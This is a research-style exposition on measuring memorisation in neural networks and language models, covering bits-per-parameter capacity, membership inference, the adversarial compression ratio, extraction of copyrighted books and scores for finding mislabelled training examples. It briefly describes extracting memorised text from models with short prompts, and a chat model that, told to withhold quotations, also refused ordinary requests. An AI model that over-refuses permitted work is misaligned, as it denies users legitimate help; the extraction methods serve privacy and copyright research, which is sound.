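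Li's experiment doesn't measure epiplexity, though. It scores a dataset mainly by the lowest loss that the network reaches on held-out data, with a lower loss counting as more structure. A sequence that only repeats 01 would score extremely well, although its epiplexity is close to zero. The experiment is good evidence against using a low loss to predict usefulness. The case against epiplexity rests instead on the argument behind the counterexample, which is that a measure that ignores the task can't distinguish relevant from irrelevant structure.

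Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) make a similar point in *Compositional Objectives* about a fast approximation of epiplexity that can be used as a training objective for image encoders. The score is higher when an encoder spreads information evenly over many directions. They prove that two sets of image features can have identical scores even though a linear classifier is perfect with one and no better than chance with the other.

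They also trained encoders on ImageNet with several targets. The encoder whose features another network could predict best reached 3.3% accuracy, while one with much less predictable features reached 7.0%. Both figures are very low for ImageNet, and training lasted only ten passes through the data, so the encoders' ranking might change with longer training.

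## Counting the bits a model stores about one example

A file of randomly generated access keys has almost no epiplexity, but a language model trained on it for long enough may be able to recite the keys. This memorization matters to anyone whose medical notes or novel ended up in the training data.

A model can complete "2, 4, 6, 8" with "10" without ever having seen that line, so reproducing a text doesn't prove that the model memorized it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) therefore count the bits a model stores about a text, subtract those that general knowledge would predict, and call the rest unintended memorization.

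### Memorised bits of a single text

The calculation compares two code lengths for the same text x, one from the trained model and one from a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language:

m(x) = max(0, ℓ_ref(x) − ℓ(x)),

where ℓ_ref(x) is the code length under the reference model and ℓ(x) the one under the trained model. If a text costs 40 bits under the reference model and 12 under the trained one, the trained model has memorised 28 bits of it. It gives the text about 270 million times the probability that the reference model does.

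If the trained model needs 45 bits, the result is zero rather than −5, because someone who has both models can encode the text with the reference model. Formally, the measure is the text's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest description) given the reference model, minus its Kolmogorov complexity given both models. These lengths can't be computed, so Morris and colleagues estimate the first from the reference model's likelihood and the second from the likelihood under whichever model gives the text the higher probability.

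The result depends on the reference model. A weaker one that needs 60 bits for the same text would raise the memorised amount from 28 bits to 48. One that had memorised the text and needed only 15 bits would lower it to 3. For real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on much more data. Such a model predicts the language well and has little capacity to spare for any one text, but it may still have memorised passages that occur many times. Using a reference model avoids the need to train a model without the text, which a leave-one-out memorisation score would require.

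When the text is random, the analyst can calculate the reference code length exactly. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the data for fine-tuning a small language model. After three passes through the data, the model had stored an average of 4.5 bits of each number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of each that appeared 4 times and 23.8 bits of each that appeared 16 times. Storing 4.5 bits makes the model about 23 times as likely to produce the number as random guessing, but it would still need millions of attempts. A test of whether the model could reproduce the number would therefore miss this partial storage. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that the model happens to produce, stored no information about these numbers because the model never produced one.

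The floor at zero can make totals too high or too low. If two unseen texts come out at +3 and −3 bits by chance, the total should be zero, but the formula gives 3. The floor can also hide learning. Before fine-tuning, one model that Tan and colleagues used needed 1,068 bits for random strings that a uniform guess encodes in 704, so fine-tuning had to remove the 364 extra bits before the measure rose above zero.

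### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues measured total capacity by training small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens, which contain nothing to generalise from. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each token takes 11 bits, so a string of 64 tokens takes 704 bits. As they added strings to the training data, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 strings.

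Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Training evidently leaves most of a parameter's physical bits unused for storage. Both capacities were achieved with gradient-based training, so a model trained with a better method might store more.

On real text, the number of memorised bits also grew with the dataset until the models reached capacity. Unintended memorisation then fell as the models began to generalise. A model that can't store every text separately does better by learning patterns that many texts share.

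Models can also generalise before they run out of capacity. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers wrap around to zero on reaching a fixed prime, so the task has an exact rule. Some models learned the rule without first memorising the training answers, even though they had far more capacity than memorising required. Larger models memorised first and learned the rule later. Song and Ye connect the difference to speed. Larger models memorise faster, and the delay in learning the rule appeared at roughly the size where memorising random answers became quicker than learning the rule.

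Several experiments from 2026 measured capacity again. Song and Ye used random labels. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used random sequences of 100 binary digits. Tan and colleagues repeated the original test with random tokens, for a whole model and for LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added for fine-tuning.

| Experiment | Material | Bits per trainable parameter |
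|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | about 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters on the same model | Random tokens | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | about 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

A close replication therefore supports the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, but the figure does not apply to all transformers. Training time alone makes a large difference, as the whole model that reached 3.95 bits per parameter after 256,000 steps had stored only 3.04 after 16,000. The placement of adapters also matters. Adapters of about the same size stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the multilayer perceptron blocks and 2.03 in the attention layers. The two lowest figures come from different tasks and training settings, and Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence as memorised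 once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France", searched extensively for good training settings and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width a model needed to recall them all grew only logarithmically. They attribute earlier findings of linear growth to too little training and tuning.

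But this comparison leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of trained numbers for every entity and relation. The table grows with the number of facts and can itself store information. The result therefore shows only that the rest of the network can stay surprisingly small. Storage per parameter is still limited, since a 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits.

### Membership inference

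Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. A simple attack computes the model's loss on the text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is below a threshold. This works only if training on a text lowers its loss by more than general learning would, and memorised bits measure that extra reduction.

Morris and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the attack's success from the ratio of model capacity to dataset size. They fitted it to results from small models, and its predictions were close for GPT-2-type models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The attack almost always succeeds when the dataset is small relative to the model's capacity, but its success rate falls to chance as the dataset grows.

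At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold roughly 3.6 billion bits. If those bits are spread evenly over a trillion training tokens, a text of 64 tokens gets less than a quarter of a bit, while the code lengths of different texts vary by many bits. Morris and colleagues conclude that this attack can't work on an average text from the training data of today's large language models. Other attacks might do better, and this one might do better on a text that the model has memorised unusually well.

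### The adversarial compression ratio

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng et al., 2024) proposes a measure of memorisation intended to be understandable to a court. The adversarial compression ratio is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly that text. If the shortest prompt for a 24-token quotation has 6 tokens, the ratio is 4. The paper counts a text from the training data as memorised if the ratio is above 1, since the model must have supplied whatever the prompt didn't contain. The automated search for short prompts may miss the shortest, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one.

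Famous quotations had high ratios, while text posted online after the models' training did not compress. The ratio also detected memorised text that a model had been told to withhold. When Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a chat model not to give famous quotations, it refused ordinary requests, but a short prompt still elicited one. They prefer the ratio to measures based on probabilities because a developer can alter a model's probabilities without changing its most likely output.

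However, a ratio above 1 in tokens does not necessarily save bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each freely chosen token in the prompt can carry up to about 15 bits, so a 6-token prompt can carry about 90 bits. If a good language model can encode ordinary English at 3 bits per token, a 24-token quotation takes only 72 bits. The prompt could then contain more information than the quotation, even though the ratio is 4.

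Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found a false positive for the test. Using Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, they obtained a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from a prompt shorter than the line. They then did the same with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, which the model can't have memorised. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't prove memorisation, though one case doesn't show how often the test fails.

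Schwarzschild and colleagues allow stricter thresholds, such as the compression that another language model that has never seen the text achieves. That would bring the ratio closer to the comparison with a reference model. They also set aside prompts such as "count from 1 to 1000", which produce a long output from a rule and reveal little about memorization.

### When output counts as evidence

Morris and colleagues object to tests of memorisation based only on a model's output. With the right prompt, a language model can produce almost any string, and a model that can add will give the correct sum for numbers it has never seen together. Models also sometimes complete, word for word, real passages that were not in their training data.

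Cooper and colleagues reply that output is evidence of memorisation if the model reproduces training text more readily than comparable text it has never seen. They prompt and score both kinds of text in the same way. Suppose 4 of 999 unseen control texts score at least as high as the text being tested. Counting that text too, 5 of the 1,000 texts score that high, so an unseen text of the same kind would do so about 0.5% of the time. They count a text as memorised only if its score beats a threshold set this way.

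They tried this on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. It reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of the training passages and for only one later passage, which turned out not to be truly unseen.

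For individual books, Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to 50-token passages with those it gave to passages from a newer book by the same author. After removing quotations from older works, they used the newer book's most probable passage as the threshold. For *The Da Vinci Code*, this was about 10⁻²¹, or 70 bits per passage. Passages that needed fewer bits covered 68.5% of the novel. For *Killer Instinct*, only one passage passed the test.

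Most of that memorised text would almost never appear in practice. The model could be expected to reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish what a model has memorised from what someone could realistically extract.

Both sides judge a text's probability against a baseline, so they are closer than they first appear. Morris and colleagues compare two models on one text, while Cooper and colleagues compare one model's results on different texts. The second approach needs no reference model, but good controls can be hard to find. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones. Cooper and colleagues also suspect that some of the supposedly unseen texts in earlier work had near-duplicates in the training data, which would make memorization look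 like general ability.

### What an average can hide

A capacity figure shows how much a model could store in total, not which texts it stored. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold 252 billion bits. A novel of 100,000 tokens, at 3 bits per token, would take up about a millionth of that, so the model could contain the whole book with no visible effect on the average.

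*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes how uneven memorisation can be. Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a short snippet of its opening, but the same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. Morris and colleagues also found outliers in their own small models, where the most heavily memorised texts tended to contain rare words. The owner of an unusual text therefore can't rely on a prediction that membership inference will fail on the average text.

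Lemley and Cooper also warn against treating 3.6 bits as a general fact about language models, since it comes from small models in a setup very different from commercial training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) already extrapolates from it, using a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to link a model's size to the number of facts it can store. The amount stored also depends on repetition. According to Basareh and colleagues, an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter when models were shown each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when they were shown it 100 times. Prior training also matters. Nguyen and colleagues found that models memorised new random sequences faster after training on others, and their largest one-layer model stored some after being shown them once.

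## Finding atypical and mislabelled examples

Morris and colleagues found that the texts models memorised most heavily tended to contain rare words. Scores for single examples, which influence and compression both provide, can therefore help to find unusual examples in a dataset. Nobody can check a million training examples by hand, but a person can inspect a few hundred if the score ranks the right ones highest.

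### Self-influence

Self-influence is the estimated influence of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. It comes from the influence formula, with the example itself as the query:

L(zᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − L(zᵢ, θ*) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(zᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ).

This score is never negative at a true minimum, because removing an example can't make the model fit that example better. If a model fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by their mean, their scores are 2.25, 1, 0.25 and 9, so 10 ranks first.

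In 2017, Koh and Liang tested self-influence on a spam filter, a logistic regression trained on 4,147 emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails, then simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects any wrong label. Checking in order of self-influence found the flipped labels sooner than checking in order of training loss, and much sooner than checking at random. The result held over 40 repeats with different flipped emails.

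Ranking examples by training loss misses those that the model fits closely only because it was trained on them. Self-influence accounts for this effect. In linear regression, it is the squared residual times the leverage. Suppose one observation has a residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.9, and another has a residual of 2 and a leverage of 0.1. The second has four times the loss, but the first has the higher self-influence, 0.9 against 0.4. The first should rank higher, because its residual would be 10 instead of 1 if the model were fitted without it.

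More recent tests have had mixed results. In *f-INE*'s test on MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, its own method and TracIn found the errors about equally well, while ordinary influence functions did slightly worse and TRAK clearly worse. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) used TracIn to compare self-influence with three scores based on a clean validation set. Self-influence was the best at finding labels flipped at random across all classes. It did worse when there were few errors, and much worse when the errors were confined to one class, as they might be with a careless or biased annotator.

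None of the four scores reliably found anomalies. In one test, Myrtakis and colleagues mixed pictures of clothing into the MNIST digits and labelled them all as the same digit. The network learned to classify these pictures perfectly, but their scores did not stand out. This is probably because the pictures reinforced each other, like the nine copies of a fact, so removing one would have changed little.

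Jørgensen and colleagues used a different score, the average influence of a training image on the test images that the network got wrong. They relabelled 20% of the 9s in MNIST as 4s. At a suitable threshold, the score caught almost 90% of the relabelled images (about 1,070) and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the others (about 40). Chest X-rays were much harder. For one misread scan, only three of the ten most harmful training scans had flipped labels, when chance would give one or two. Some of the others had odd patterns or artefacts, so the score picked out unusual scans as well as wrong labels.

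Estimates from a finished model can also miss a wrong label that the model has learned thoroughly, because well-fitted examples tend to get low scores. This can happen even if retraining without that example would change the prediction completely.

### Memorisation measured by retraining

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured the effect by retraining. They define the memorisation of example i as

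P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i),

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. This is also a kind of self-influence, but it measures accuracy instead of loss. Direct measurement on a dataset of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs, so they estimated all the scores together:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it. Repeat this 2,000 times for ImageNet and 4,000 times for MNIST and CIFAR-100.
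2. For each image, divide the networks into those that trained on it and those that didn't.
3. Subtract the second group's accuracy on the image from the first group's.

Of 4,000 networks, about 2,800 have trained on any given image and 1,200 have not. If 98% of the first group and 20% of the second classify the image correctly, its score is 0.78.

Images with memorisation scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. In ImageNet, 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though some had wrong labels.

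Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorised training images that clearly helped the model classify a particular test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the dataset, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the drop was on the test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. However, the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs taken together, because of how the images were collected.

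They also tried using the features of one network trained on all the data and retraining only the last layer on each subset, which made training 720 times faster. The number of CIFAR-100 images scoring above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38, because the features already contained most of what the network had memorised. This is a reason to be cautious about the anomaly and X-ray results above, since both studies computed influence or curvature only for the last layer.

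### The long-tail account

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that networks memorise examples that look like mistakes because real data contains many rare kinds of example. A class such as "bird" contains many species, poses and settings, most of them uncommon. These rare kinds form the long tail of the distribution.

Suppose exactly one of the 50,000 bird photographs in a dataset shows a certain species. If the species is about that rare in bird photographs generally, memorising the label will help with about one in 50,000 future photographs. If the photograph is an oddity that will never recur, memorising its label gains nothing. The algorithm can't tell from a single photograph which is the case. Ignoring all such examples would lose the useful ones, so the best strategy is to memorise both kinds.

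The gain per example is tiny, but there are many such examples. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are the only ones of their kind, and an algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

The same argument applies to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind, its label is the best available evidence, and a learner should fit that label as long as it is more likely to be right than wrong. If many similar examples have a different label, the learner can infer the correct label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

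In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a network memorises less. They gave each training image an additional random label and trained a small classifier to predict it from the network's features. Because the random labels are unrelated to the images, the classifier can succeed only if the features identify individual images. They then discouraged memorisation by penalising the classifier's success.

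On a version of ImageNet in which some classes had few training images, the penalty lowered accuracy on those classes, as the long-tail account predicts. But on ordinary ImageNet, it raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Memorisation therefore seems to help mainly where examples are scarce.

Becker and colleagues also object to calling the 2020 score memorisation. On CIFAR-100, the score had a correlation of only 0.08 with how often the extra classifier got an image's random label right. They argue that the score measures an image's uniqueness, because two near-duplicates can both get low scores even if the network has memorised them. Uniqueness may be more useful for finding unusual examples, but the score will miss a mislabelled image that has a mislabelled duplicate.

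### Pruning identified exemplars

A different way to find unusual examples is to compress the network and see which predictions change. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, did this by pruning, which sets a chosen share of the weights to zero during training:

1. Train 30 full networks, and 30 more at each of four levels of pruning (30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the weights).
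2. For each test image, find the label that the full networks predict most often and the one that the pruned networks predict most often.
3. If the two differ, mark the image as a pruning identified exemplar.

Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but it changed the most common prediction for 10.3% of the test images. At the three lower pruning levels, the shares were 3.6%, 4.4% and 6.1%. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Rounding the weights to 16 bits left accuracy almost unchanged but changed the most common prediction for about 4% of the images, more than pruning 30% of the weights did.

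Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 marked and unmarked ImageNet images, without telling them which were which.

| What people saw | Marked images | Unmarked images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Class very similar to another | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blur, added text or other corruption | 13.7% | 14.4% |

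Full networks correctly classified only 39.8% of the marked images, so leaving these images out of the test raised accuracy from 76.8% to 81.2%. Because the researchers did not remove anything from the training data, this increase doesn't show that a network would learn better without such images.

The method needs far fewer networks than the 2,000 that Feldman and Zhang trained on ImageNet, and it works on images without labels. But it can't detect a wrong label on a clear picture. If an ordinary photograph of a cat is labelled as a dog, the full and pruned networks will both classify it as a cat, so the method won't mark it. Self-influence is better suited to finding such errors because it depends on the label. The method mainly marks images that are difficult to classify, so *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) proposes using it to choose images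 for an expert to inspect.

### From loss to bits

Pruning compresses the network, but a code length for each example gives a closer link between compression and influence. A label's code length in bits is the classifier's loss on it divided by ln 2 (about 0.693). Dividing the leave-one-out effect of an example on itself by ln 2 therefore gives

[L(zᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − L(zᵢ, θ)] / ln 2 = log₂ (p / p₋ᵢ),

where p and p₋ᵢ are the probabilities that the model gives to the label after training with and without the example. This is the number of extra bits needed to encode the label when the model has not trained on it. If leaving out an image lowers the probability of its label from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.105 to 2.303. The difference of 2.197 corresponds to 3.17 bits.

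Self-influence divided by ln 2 then estimates these bits from a single trained model. The result resembles unintended memorization, except that the reference model is the same model retrained without the example.

If a network fits every training label almost perfectly, p is close to 1, and the bits saved nearly equal the label's code length under the retrained model. Ranking examples by exact leave-one-out effect then gives almost the same order as ranking them by the code lengths of their labels under models trained without them. A prequential code gives a label this same code length if the label comes last.

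Bits can also distinguish cases that accuracy treats as similar. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for one image and from 0.9 to 0.001 for another, the drops are 0.8 and 0.899, but in bits they are 3.2 and 9.8. In the second case, the rest of the data strongly contradicts the label, which may mean the label is wrong. However, networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar images, so a rare but correct case can take just as many bits.

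### Smooth unique information

The bits above concern only the example's own label. In *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information* (2021), Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues measure how much an example changes the whole model. They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of trained weights with and without the example. In coding terms, this is the average number of extra bits needed to describe the weights of a model trained with the example when the code is designed for models trained without it.

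If training always produces the same weights from the same data, the divergence is infinite whenever the two sets of weights differ. The remedy is to add random noise to the weights, which makes it finite. With noise of covariance Σ, it becomes

½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ),

where w and w₋ᵢ are the weights after training with and without the example. Dividing by ln 2 again gives bits. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with noise of variance 1, removing the 10 moves the fit from 4 to 2, so the 10 provides 2.9 bits. Removing the 3 moves the fit by only a third, so the 3 provides 0.08 bits. Less noise would increase both figures, so the ranking means more than the absolute numbers.

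An influence function estimates the shift w − w₋ᵢ. If the noise is larger in directions where the loss is flatter, so that Σ⁻¹ is proportional to H, substituting this estimate gives a constant times the self-influence, ∇L(zᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ). Both scores then rank the examples in the same order.

A second version measures the change in the model's predictions on other inputs rather than the change in its weights. Harutyunyan and colleagues estimated both versions by treating the network as linear in its weights, which worked well for pretrained networks. For a ResNet-18 classifying cats and dogs, the estimated changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with those from retraining, compared with 0.53 for influence functions. For a small network trained from scratch, influence functions did better, with a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.03 for the linear estimate.

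On average, mislabelled examples provided more information than correctly labelled ones. In a set of 200 cats and 4,000 dogs, the cats also provided more information than the dogs, although their labels were correct. Removing the least informative examples made little difference to accuracy at first. But once more than 80% of the data had been removed, keeping only the most informative examples gave worse results than keeping only the least informative ones, because some of the most informative examples were outliers.

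### Wrong labels and rare cases

All the scores that use the label measure how poorly the rest of the data predicts an example, and wrong labels and rare cases are both hard to predict. In the list 1, 2, 3 and 10, the 10 may be a typing error or a correct measurement of something uncommon, and its self-influence is 9 either way. A more exact Hessian, more retraining or a conversion to bits would not distinguish the two cases, because the data is the same in both.

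More data of the same kind can separate atypical examples from mislabelled ones. According to *APEX* (2026), earlier work by D'souza and colleagues found that rare but valid examples and noisy ones behave differently during training, and that only the uncertainty about the valid ones is reducible. Suppose an unusual example is a photograph of a rare dog breed labelled "dog". After 50 more correctly labelled photographs of that breed are added, the original no longer stands out, whereas it would stand out even more if its label had been "cat".

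*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) flags an example as mislabelled if it fits better under the nearest other class than under its own. This works even after a network has learned the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the share of images flagged was 54% to 96% of the true error rate, compared with at most 6% for methods based on the network's predictions or feature margins. Retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, though a gain that large is possible only when the original labels are very bad. The rule could still misjudge a correctly labelled example that resembles another class, such as a whale that looks like a fish.

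Deleting every example a detector flags is risky when errors are few. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three detectors on 870,514 apps. All three flagged the same 7,598 apps. Removing these hardly changed the model's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Removing every app flagged by any detector lowered the AUC by 0.023, from a baseline of about 0.79, so the larger group evidently contained many apps that were useful for training.

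*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) found that no detection method was best in every setting, and that results varied with the type of error, the number of classes, the network and the length of training. A person can inspect the examples at the top of the list and correct any wrong labels. Correctly labelled examples should stay, and it may be worth collecting more like them.
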